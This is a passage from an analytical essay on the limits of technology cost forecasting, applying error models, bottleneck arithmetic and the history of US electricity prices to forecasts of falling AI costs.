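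expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × *A*/(1 + *θ*²)

where *A* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), and *K* is now the estimate. The formula is approximate when *m* is small.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They used only five past changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. With *θ* at zero, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With *θ* at 0.63, predicted and actual errors matched well at almost every horizon. They chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, so some of the agreement is built in, but one number couldn't have matched twenty horizons if the formula had the wrong shape. Estimating *θ* separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.25, which is more worrying because the higher value may be making up for other flaws in the model.

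One forecast for solar modules was based on 33 yearly price changes, which had a volatility of 0.15. It predicted that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### A ten-year error bar for AI

AI has about five yearly price changes to extrapolate from, counting from the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The variance of the forecast error is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast, this is 10 + 100/5, or 30, with five changes, and 10 + 100/50, or 12, with fifty. The 10 comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data can remove it. The rest comes from not knowing the true rate of decline, which accounts for two thirds of the variance with five changes and a sixth with fifty.

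Collecting prices more often wouldn't solve the problem of a short record, because the estimated rate in the random-walk model depends only on the first and last costs in the record. Testing more models can make those two numbers more accurate, but the record only gets longer as time passes.

Turning the factor of 30 into a range of prices requires a rate and a volatility. If the price of a given level of AI performance falls fivefold a year, the low end of the overall estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, then *μ* is 1.61 and the central forecast is for an almost ten-million-fold fall in ten years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, and their fitted curve for this pattern suggests a *K* of about 0.7 for AI. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since their fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, had a *μ* of only 0.84.

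| Ten-year AI forecast | 5 yearly changes | 50 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* + *τ*²/*m* | 30 | 12 |
| The same, corrected for autocorrelation | 51 | 22 |
| 95% range for the total price fall | 560-fold to 170-billion-fold | 16,000-fold to 6-billion-fold |
| The same, as an average yearly fall | 1.9-fold to 13-fold | 2.6-fold to 9.5-fold |

With five observations, the top of the forecast range for the price of AI in ten years is about 300 million times the bottom. A forecast of a single price is therefore close to meaningless, even if nothing about the process changes. Forecasting that the price will fall is much safer, because even at the top of the range, a task that costs $1 today would cost less than a fifth of a cent.

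Even that reassurance depends on the volatility, *K*, which the ranges in the table treat as known. If forecasters had to estimate *K* from the same five changes and got 0.7, the range for the average yearly fall would widen to between 1.25-fold and 20-fold. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a straight line relating volatility to speed, which gives a *K* of about 1.2 for AI. The 95% range would then include a small price rise.

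The central forecast is a median, which can mislead anyone planning a budget. A price can turn out thousands of times higher than expected, but it can't fall below zero, so the average over all outcomes is far above the median. With five observations, a *K* of 0.7 and the correction for autocorrelation, the median price falls almost ten-million-fold, while the average price falls only about 40-fold.

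### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Solar power is probably the best-documented case of overly cautious forecasting. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013. The trend was clear by 2010, yet energy modelers expected it to slow sharply.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections, made by nine modeling teams, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, solar systems became about 80% cheaper, compared with 23% in the average projection. Extrapolating a decline of 10% a year, roughly solar's long-run rate, would have predicted a 65% fall.

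The modelers call these figures projections rather than forecasts, but the models inform international climate policy, and their errors all ran in the same direction. Way and colleagues attribute much of the error to "floor costs," the minimum costs a model allows. Solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and the modelers lowered them in later versions with little explanation of how they chose the new values. They added constraints because a model that includes Wright's law otherwise tends to put all its investment into the technology whose cost falls fastest with experience.

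Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts of Wright's law with error bars. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs were within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. These hindcasts used actual later production figures, so they somewhat overstate how accurate the method would be in a real forecast.

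Individual experts have also done worse than simple formulas. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' and formulas' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The ranges from Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policy and market changes sped it up. As CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes, the study covers one period and a set of related technologies, so it may amount to fewer than six independent tests.

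The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years risk being "laughed out of the room." Fear of ridicule can't fully explain the forecasting errors, because experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Experts seem to have expected both the fall in solar costs and the rise in nuclear costs to stop, but both continued.

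*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many of the cost projections energy modelers use for solar power and batteries are still too high.

Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for forecasting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a test on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The method could help with new technologies whose records are too short to extrapolate.

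### Computing forecasts and the rest

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 predictions are a broader test because they cover products and services as well as costs. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, sorted the graded predictions into nine fields. Predictions in computing and communication were far more accurate than those in the other eight.

One plausible reason is that the computing forecasts relied on steady declines in the cost of components, which had no equivalent in most other fields. Even so, Kahn and Wiener underestimated the trend. The economist John Kay, rereading their predictions about three decades later, noted that they foresaw pagers and perhaps pocket phones, but expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer. They didn't foresee that processing would become cheap enough for everyone to own a computer. They overestimated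 progress in transport, expecting personal flying platforms and giant supersonic jets. Kay concluded that electronics, "one extraordinary sector," had led people to exaggerate the pace of change everywhere else.

Extrapolating a trend also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about its consequences. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists and judged only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's to be accurate, although Kurzweil relies heavily on exponential trends. Luu criticizes him for, among other things, assuming that exponential progress must continue and interpreting the facts too generously. This is one person's grading, and a more lenient grader would reach a higher figure. But it fits the pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list, where a forecaster could be right that computing would get cheaper and wrong about how people would use it.

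### Which technologies are in the data

The most serious weakness of these studies is their choice of technologies. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database isn't a representative sample, because it comes from experience curves already published by others. Researchers have little reason to draw such a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Many of the entries are industrial chemicals from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group.

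Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further, dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not fallen significantly. These included crude oil, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They made that decision using each technology's whole record, so a forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known to leave out nuclear power. Their error bars therefore describe the uncertainty for a technology that keeps improving, but leave out the risk that it won't. That risk is considerable, since Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

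Farmer and Lafond checked whether a few technologies were driving their results by removing a random half of the 53 and repeating this 10,000 times. The errors grew in much the same way each time. This is good evidence that the formula holds among improving technologies, but the test didn't cover those they had already excluded.

AI's measured prices have fallen faster than those of anything in the database, so for now it clearly doesn't belong in the same category as corn and crude oil. But five years is a short time in which to establish that it belongs with transistors, so a forecaster should probably add some probability that the decline will stall to the ranges in the table above.

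### When a trend breaks

Extrapolation assumes that the future will resemble the past, which isn't always true. Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks in trend, so their measured forecast errors include the errors these breaks caused. The breaks were evidently not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest period Farmer and Lafond could test with a reasonable number of technologies. If rates of decline changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

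When forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. In the cases Meng and colleagues studied, costs fell faster than predicted. Nagy and colleagues mention that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for only a few decades.

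A forecaster who expects a decline to level off could fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens, but this doesn't seem to improve the forecast. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared S-curves with a simple statistical extrapolation of past values. They found that the two forecast technological development about equally well, and they recommend the simpler method. Most progress may well flatten eventually, but forecasters can rarely tell from the data when it will flatten until it has.

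Physical limits and material shortages are better reasons to expect a cost trend to break than the shape of its curve. Solar prices edged up in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive, and Gambhir warned that prices could hit floors as they fell. However, the record of modelers' floor costs is a reason to doubt any particular floor. For AI, forecasters would similarly need to work out which recent savings are repeatable, and they can't do that from price history alone.

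### Whether production drives costs down

The data behind Wright's law fit several explanations. A common interpretation is that people learn by doing, so making more of something makes it cheaper. But lower prices may instead attract more buyers and so raise production, or something else, such as general scientific progress, could cause both the lower prices and the higher production. Lafond and colleagues cite research that found large improvements in technologies before anyone had produced them in quantity, which is hard to explain by learning on the production line.

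The Second World War provides a rare test of how much production itself lowers costs, because the US government ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with their price. The United States went from having the world's 18th-largest military to making two thirds of the military equipment used by both sides, and then cut production abruptly. Since production didn't grow at a steady exponential rate, its effect is easier to separate from that of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied this episode and, according to a summary by Way and colleagues, attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production and half to a general trend.

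The cause of falling costs matters a great deal to a forecast if production growth changes, but hardly at all if growth continues as before, because both laws then produce the same forecast. If the wartime split applied to AI, a collapse in AI investment would slow the decline in costs without stopping it, and a government or company could speed up the decline by buying more.

Applying Wright's law to AI would also require deciding what to count as production. Tokens sold, chips made and models trained are all candidates, and they have grown at different rates. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that a similar choice matters for electrolyzers. Several defensible ways of modeling how experience spreads between designs and regions give materially different cost projections from the same learning rate. The error bars in this literature don't include uncertainty from such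 choices. The generalized Moore's law requires no count of production, which favors it for a first forecast of AI costs, but it can't predict what would happen if the industry stopped growing.

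## The case that the costs left unimproved set the price

Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law treat the cost of a technology as a single number. But the cost of a kilowatt-hour, a phone call or a finished piece of AI work has many components, and usually only some of them are falling. On the structural view, abundance forecasts fail because forecasters extrapolate the falling component and ignore the rest, which buyers still pay. One utility executive called cheap nuclear electricity a myth because fuel was only a small part of customers' bills.

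### The arithmetic of cost shares

Suppose a component makes up a share *s* of total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The total falls to this fraction of its original level:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

If the component is 20% of the total cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by 18%, to 0.82 of the original (0.80 + 0.02). The component is then 2.4% of the new total, so making it ten times cheaper again lowers that total by only 2.2%.

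| Component's cost | Total, if it began at 20% | Fall in total since the row above | Total, if it began at 90% | Fall in total since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | | 100 | |
| 10 times cheaper | 82 | 18% | 19 | 81% |
| 100 times cheaper | 80.2 | 2.2% | 10.9 | 43% |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 80.02 | 0.2% | 10.1 | 7% |

The right-hand columns are more likely to mislead a forecaster, because the early decline makes it look as if the whole technology is getting cheaper. If a component makes up 95% of the cost and halves in price every year while the rest stays fixed, the total falls by 48% in the first year, 45% in the second and 41% in the third. With noisy data, that would look like a steady trend. By the tenth year, the total is falling by less than 2% a year.

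Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computing speed in 1967. If a program spends 95% of its time on work that many processors can share and 5% on steps that must run one after another, even unlimited processors cannot make it more than 20 times faster.

The formula holds the prices of the other components constant, but they may well rise. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Workers in other industries have become far more productive and their wages have risen, so orchestras have to pay more to keep their players. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If the unimproved 80% in the first example became 2% more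 expensive each year after inflation, the 18% saving would disappear in a little over ten years.

### Weak links and substitution

The formula also assumes that users need every component in fixed proportions. Economists measure how far they can depart from those proportions by the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). It is the percentage by which users increase their use of one component relative to the others when its relative price falls by 1%. With the kind of equation that growth economists normally use, the total falls to

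[(1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^(*σ* − 1)]^(1/(1 − *σ*))

When *σ* is zero, this formula reduces to the simpler one above, and when *σ* is one, it becomes *k*^(−*s*). The table shows how much the result depends on *σ* for a component that starts at 20% of the cost.

| *σ* | Total when the component is 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 74% | 73% |
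| 1 | 63% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% | 0% |

If the elasticity of substitution between components is below one, the unimproved components set a floor under the total cost. At one or above, users keep replacing the expensive components with the cheap one, so a single improving component can make the whole good nearly free. The structural view therefore depends on low substitutability.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019, with a model in which the tasks that people still perform limit what automation can achieve. Jones and Tonetti extend it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, a machine can fully replace a person within any one task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other. They call such tasks weak links because, even if every task but one had unlimited output, the remaining task would limit what the economy could produce.

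They set *σ*, the value for substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most of the studies they cite on how easily firms substitute machines for workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model *σ* must be lower than the value for machines and workers. They also point to the share of business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so if computers were good substitutes for everything else, their share should have grown. The pattern isn't perfectly consistent, because the share did grow in the late 1990s, from 3.7%.

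When *σ* is low, even extreme automation raises output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that producing it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 2% if *σ* were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Infinite productivity in all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income would raise output by just under 20% if *σ* were 0.3, but would more than triple it if *σ* were 0.75.

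These results apply only if the output of all other tasks stays the same. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks and produced as much value there as they had before, the gain from automating cognitive work would be nearly 80% rather than 20%. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on what displaced workers do next, though even the larger gain is far from abundance.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to weak links. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, Jones and Tonetti project growth approaching 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner and so predicts at least 30% by then. Both sides accept that growth could become explosive once machines do everything.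 Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will not come until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

### What kind of technology gets cheap

The arithmetic shows how much a bottleneck matters, meaning a component or step that improves slowly and so limits the whole. It doesn't show which components will become bottlenecks. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a mathematical answer. In their model, changing any one component affects the cost of *d* components, counting itself. An innovator picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and for everything it affects, and keeps the change only if those components become cheaper in total. After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to

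*t*^(−1/(*γd*))

where *t* is the number of attempts and *γ* (gamma) is the difficulty of improving a single component. If attempts grow in step with production, this is Wright's law.

With *γ* at one and no links between components, cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. If each component affects two others, cost falls by only 21% per doubling, which is typical of real technologies. The number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate. Links slow progress because linked components have to improve together. When a stand-alone component has fallen to a tenth of its maximum cost, one random change in ten will make it cheaper. When three linked components have each fallen that far, only about one in 220 will lower their combined cost.

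If some components are linked to more of the others, the component that improves most slowly comes to dominate the total cost. It improves rarely, but sometimes by a lot, so the total cost falls in steps. McNerney and colleagues derived these results mathematically and checked them in simulations. Real engineers search less randomly than in the model, and they can redesign a product to reduce the links between components.

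Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) compared 12 low-carbon technologies in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* and argue that costs fall slowly when a design is complex or when each installation needs customizing. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, engineers take longer to refine a highly complex technology because it is hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. Customization presumably slows learning because a lesson from one site may not apply at the next.

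Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers measure both characteristics in several ways. A researcher could therefore call a technology complex only after its cost has failed to fall. The expert ratings described earlier for geothermal power use the same two characteristics, but researchers have tested them on only a few technologies.

*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) makes a related distinction between "lumpy" technologies, which come in large, expensive units, and "granular" ones, which come in small, cheap units. It reports that granular technologies spread faster, improve faster and carry less risk.

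Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion after helping to plan 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), he recounts that builders chose from a few standard designs according to the slope of the mountain and applied what they learned in one district to the next. The program finished years early. Builders of a one-off project, by contrast, have to get it right the first time, which people are bad at.

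His database of about 16,000 completed projects in 136 countries shows how far construction costs exceeded the original estimates. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* gives these averages:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
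| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |

Solar power had the smallest overrun of any type of project in the database. Nuclear power had the largest of these six, but Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* lists even larger averages from Flyvbjerg's data for the Olympic Games (157%) and nuclear storage (238%). Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues at Boston University found much the same pattern in 662 energy projects, according to Hurley's report for the university. Nuclear plants exceeded their budgets by 102.5% on average, while solar and transmission projects often came in early or under budget.

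An overrun only measures how far a project missed its own estimate. An average overrun of 120% means nuclear plants cost, on average, 2.2 times what their planners expected. Fossil fuel plants may stay near their budgets because builders know what such plants cost, which doesn't mean the plants are getting cheaper. Overruns are better evidence of how well an industry learns from its past projects than of whether its costs are falling.

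AI mixes the two kinds of technology, since factories mass-produce its chips but builders have to fit each data center to its site and power supply.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their essay, separates progress in AI models from the development of useful products, and both from slower changes in how people and organizations work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the economic effects to take decades even if models improve quickly. If they are right, an abundance forecast could be correct about the price of tokens and wrong about the consequences for users.

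Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, and change how they hired and trained workers, before they saw large gains. For AI, they cite a finding from August 2024 that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

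Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology is a good example of forecasting from one improving component. In 2016 the AI researcher said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Yet the profession is now projected to grow for decades, according to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. He adds that the growth doesn't seem to be due to any particular ability in which radiologists outperform AI. If so, a forecaster couldn't have found the bottleneck by listing the tasks in the job and checking which ones AI could do.

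Even impressive demonstrations can leave out some of the costs. In May 2026, Google reported that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't disclosed how many attempts it took to write the prompt. Ten hours of work by an engineer paid $100 an hour would cost more than the tokens.

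Critics have objected that self-improving AI could overcome these limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied to one of them, the writer Scott Alexander, that many bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. In their experience, the parts of a job that AI speeds up are rarely the bottleneck, because earlier software has already captured much of the available gain. The remaining bottlenecks are often regulatory. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself, but at the time they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. OpenAI has since used GPT-5.6 to reduce its own serving costs, a modest step in that direction.

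*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The objection is fair, because both sides would expect a slow start. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI would affect the labor market slowly, citing average growth and unemployment below 5%, but thought that its dangers were abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that their economic argument doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything.

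Some evidence from 2026 is harder to fit with slow adoption. The customers who told Altman they had spent their whole annual AI budget in one quarter had clearly changed their habits quickly, and the cost of AI itself was what limited them.

### Telling a temporary bottleneck from a lasting one

The best reply to the structural view is that people work harder to improve a component once it becomes a bottleneck. In the earlier example, the component that began at 90% of the cost became ten times cheaper, which raised the rest from 10% of the total to 53%. Making the rest a tenth cheaper now saves 5.3% of the total instead of 1%, so engineers have much more reason to improve the components that lagged behind, or to find a way to do without them.

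Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support this. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, the economy would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from using machines for tasks that people had previously done. The exact figure is uncertain, because it falls to 57% if *σ* is 0.1, and the estimates of which tasks businesses had automated came from ChatGPT. When Jones and Tonetti halved the estimated rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

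Complete solar power systems became about 80% cheaper during the 2010s. Cheaper modules alone could have done this only if modules had made up at least 80% of the cost in 2010. Otherwise, other components, such as mounting and wiring, or the labor of installation must have become cheaper too. Modelers who set a minimum cost for solar power were in effect arguing that the costs left unimproved would set the price, and they had to keep lowering that minimum.

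But some bottlenecks persist even when their costs are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

A forecaster can't tell a temporary bottleneck from a lasting one by watching the total. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the whole business sector, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not some tasks stay impossible to automate. The slow component's own cost is more informative. If it is falling, even slowly, the bottleneck is probably temporary. If it has stayed flat through decades of well-funded attempts to reduce it, the bottleneck is more likely to last. If nobody has tried to improve the component because it used to be a trivial part of the total cost, there is little evidence either way.

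A working alternative is also a good sign, even if it is still too expensive, because a forecaster can track its cost. If the same component costs far less in one country than in another, physics can't be the obstacle, and the explanation is more likely rules, wages or organization. A legislature could remove a legal bottleneck in a year, even though better technology may never do so.

Forecasters also need to estimate how long removing a bottleneck will take. Someone who predicted in 1890 that electric power would transform factory productivity within ten years would have been wrong by decades, even though factory owners eventually removed the bottleneck.

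## Electricity: how long a cost decline lasts

Electricity is a good test of whether a long cost decline is evidence of further decline. In the United States, its inflation-adjusted price fell for about 90 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The price rose sharply for a decade after 1973 and has never returned to that year's low. In 1970, a forecaster had a record of decline more than twice as long as those for transistors or solar modules discussed earlier.

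### The forecasts

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric utility, made one of the earliest abundance forecasts in an 1898 speech at Purdue University, which the Scientific American Supplement printed. He said that power stations had struggled to break even at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1881–82, but that by 1898 many made good profits at 7 cents. He predicted that in far less than 20 years electricity for all purposes would be "within the reach of the smallest householder and the poorest citizen."

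*The Electrical Millennium*, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted from Collier's Weekly in 1917, reported that the price of electricity for lighting had fallen 70% since 1896. Coal, clothing, food, rent and taxes had risen by an average of 48%, so electricity had become about 80% cheaper relative to them.

Edison went further than Insull. In 1910, in a passage that Grist reprints, he said electricity "ought to be as cheap as oxygen, for it can not be destroyed." He imagined a future in which every community stored power from sunshine, wind and tides. His reasoning was weak, because energy can be indestructible and still be expensive to collect and deliver in a useful form. He gave no date for this future, so nobody can score the forecast. An undated Edison text from the State Historical Society of Iowa makes a more modest prediction, that electricity would be cheap enough for "the humblest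 tenement dweller."

In 1921 Charles Steinmetz predicted what life would be like in 2021 for a Massachusetts newspaper, in an article that Gizmodo quotes at length. He wrote that electricity would be so cheap that "it will not pay to have meters installed." Households would instead pay something like a tax on each plug, as they then paid for water by the faucet. Nobody would think of asking a visiting friend to pay for recharging an electric car. In another passage, which Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2021) quotes, Steinmetz called electrical development "still in its infancy."

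### The price record

The federal table *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2007* gives household prices in 2000 dollars. The latest annual figure comes from the US Energy Information Administration's page *Factors affecting electricity prices*.

| Year | Household price per kilowatt-hour at the time | In 2000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | 17 cents | more than $3 |
| 1932 | 5.6 cents | 60 to 70 cents |
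| 1960 | 2.6 cents | 12.4 cents |
| 1973 | 2.5 cents | 7.9 cents |
| 1983 | 7.2 cents | 11.0 cents |
| 2000 | 8.2 cents | 8.2 cents |
| 2025 | 17.3 cents | 9 to 10 cents |

The constant-dollar figures for 1900, 1932 and 2025 are rough because price indexes differ somewhat, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on the index. Electricity became about 40 times cheaper between 1900 and 1973, and is now somewhat more expensive than in 1973. EIA's *Retail electricity prices closely tracked inflation over the last 10 years* puts the real increase in household prices between 2013 and 2023 at less than 1%. Prices have risen faster since, and EIA expects households to pay an average of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026.

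Steinmetz's forecast was a reasonable extrapolation when he made it. In *Forward into the Past*, a study of productivity in American power plants, Gordon (1992) reports that the real price of electricity fell 7.4% a year between 1899 and 1923. That rate implies a price of about 70 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1921, in 2000 dollars. Another century at the same rate would have brought it to about 0.03 cents by 2021. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would then owe about $3 a year, probably less than the cost of reading its meter.

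The actual price in 2021 was about 9 cents, or nearly 300 times as much. Steinmetz was right about the direction, but the price fell by an average of only about 2% a year over the century of his forecast. His date has passed. The 30% tolerance described earlier would extend it to 2051, but the forecast is unlikely to come true by then because the price has risen since 1973. He was partly right about the consequences for users. He correctly predicted electric heating and cooling controlled by a thermostat, ovens that switch themselves off, and cars that people charge at home, but households still have meters.

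### Why the price fell

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Coal supplied about half of the country's electricity over its history, so this covers much of what utilities spent on generation. They calculated the cost per kilowatt-hour as

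*M* + (*P* + *T*)/(*ρη*) + *S* × *R*/(8,760 × *F*)

*M* is the cost of operating and maintaining the plant. The second term is the cost of fuel. *P* is the price of a ton of coal at the mine, *T* is the cost of transporting it, *ρ* is the energy it contains, and *η* is the plant's thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy it turns into electricity. The third term is the cost of capital. *S* is the construction cost per kilowatt of capacity, and *R* is the share of that cost the owner must pay each year on a 30-year loan. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and *F* is the capacity factor, the plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year.

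In 2006 dollars, the cost fell from about 30 cents in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose to just under 5 cents by 2006. The table shows how much each variable contributed. A negative number means the variable moved the cost in the opposite direction to the overall change.

| Variable | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | 55% | 1% |
| Capacity factor | 26% | −5% |
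| Construction cost | 12% | 88% |
| Operation and maintenance | 11% | 10% |
| Transport of coal | 3% | −16% |
| Interest rate | −1% | 13% |
| Price of coal at the mine | −2% | −5% |
| Energy content of coal | −4% | 14% |

The shares depend on one another, so they are only a rough guide. Construction costs fell more than fivefold between 1902 and 1970, and would have accounted for a much larger share if plants hadn't also become more efficient and run for more hours. The maintenance figures before 1938 are estimates based on fuel costs.

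The earliest coal plants turned less than 3% of coal's energy into electricity, but by about 1960 the average was above 30%. Engineers did this mainly by using hotter steam at higher pressure, which required stronger metals. Gordon cites the historian Richard Hirsh, who traced many of the postwar gains to steel alloys developed for aircraft and artillery during the Second World War.

Generating units also grew. In 1948, 58% of new units were smaller than 50 megawatts, and by 1987, 60% were larger than 500 megawatts. Engineers assumed that making a unit 1% larger added only about 0.6% to its cost, because a vessel's volume grows faster than its surface. Under that rule, doubling a unit's size cuts the cost per kilowatt by 24%. Gordon argues that technology limited the size of early units more than demand did. Utilities in the late 1940s often installed two or more small units in one plant,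 which would make little sense if a single large one had been available for less.

Insull lowered costs by raising the capacity factor. Early stations mostly powered lamps, so their generators stood idle for much of the day while the owners still owed interest on them. Suppose a generator's owner pays $100 a year in loan payments for each kilowatt of capacity. Those payments add 6.8 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour if the generator runs 4 hours a day, but only 2.3 cents if it runs 12.

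Insull explained in 1898 that interest and management costs per unit would fall as the load grew, so the current profitable price was no guide to future ones. Utilities therefore looked for customers who needed power at different times, which managers called improving the "diversity factor." They also marketed electricity hard, and Collier's Weekly joked that anyone who used less electricity than he could was "a marked man" to the company's sales agents.

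### Why it stopped

Each of these sources of savings had a limit. American plants' average efficiency stopped rising around 1960 and has stayed at 32 to 34%. McNerney and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a typical modern steam cycle at about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that, or about 32%. Some plants reached 40% in the 1960s, but they needed expensive steels. Gordon reports that raising steam temperatures by 100 degrees between the 1950s and 1960s increased corrosive activity fiftyfold. Average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan, however, so the American limit was partly economic. American utilities presumably found it cheaper to burn more coal than to build more efficient plants.

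Larger units were the next source of savings to run out. In the 1970s, 100-megawatt units were available to run about 83% of the time and 900-megawatt units only 63%, according to figures Gordon cites. McNerney and colleagues use an estimate, based on units built between 1960 and 1980, that each doubling in size cut the construction cost per kilowatt by about 12%. On that estimate, a 900-megawatt unit would cost a third less per kilowatt than a 100-megawatt one. Its extra downtime reduces that saving to less than 12%, and the larger unit also needed more maintenance workers.

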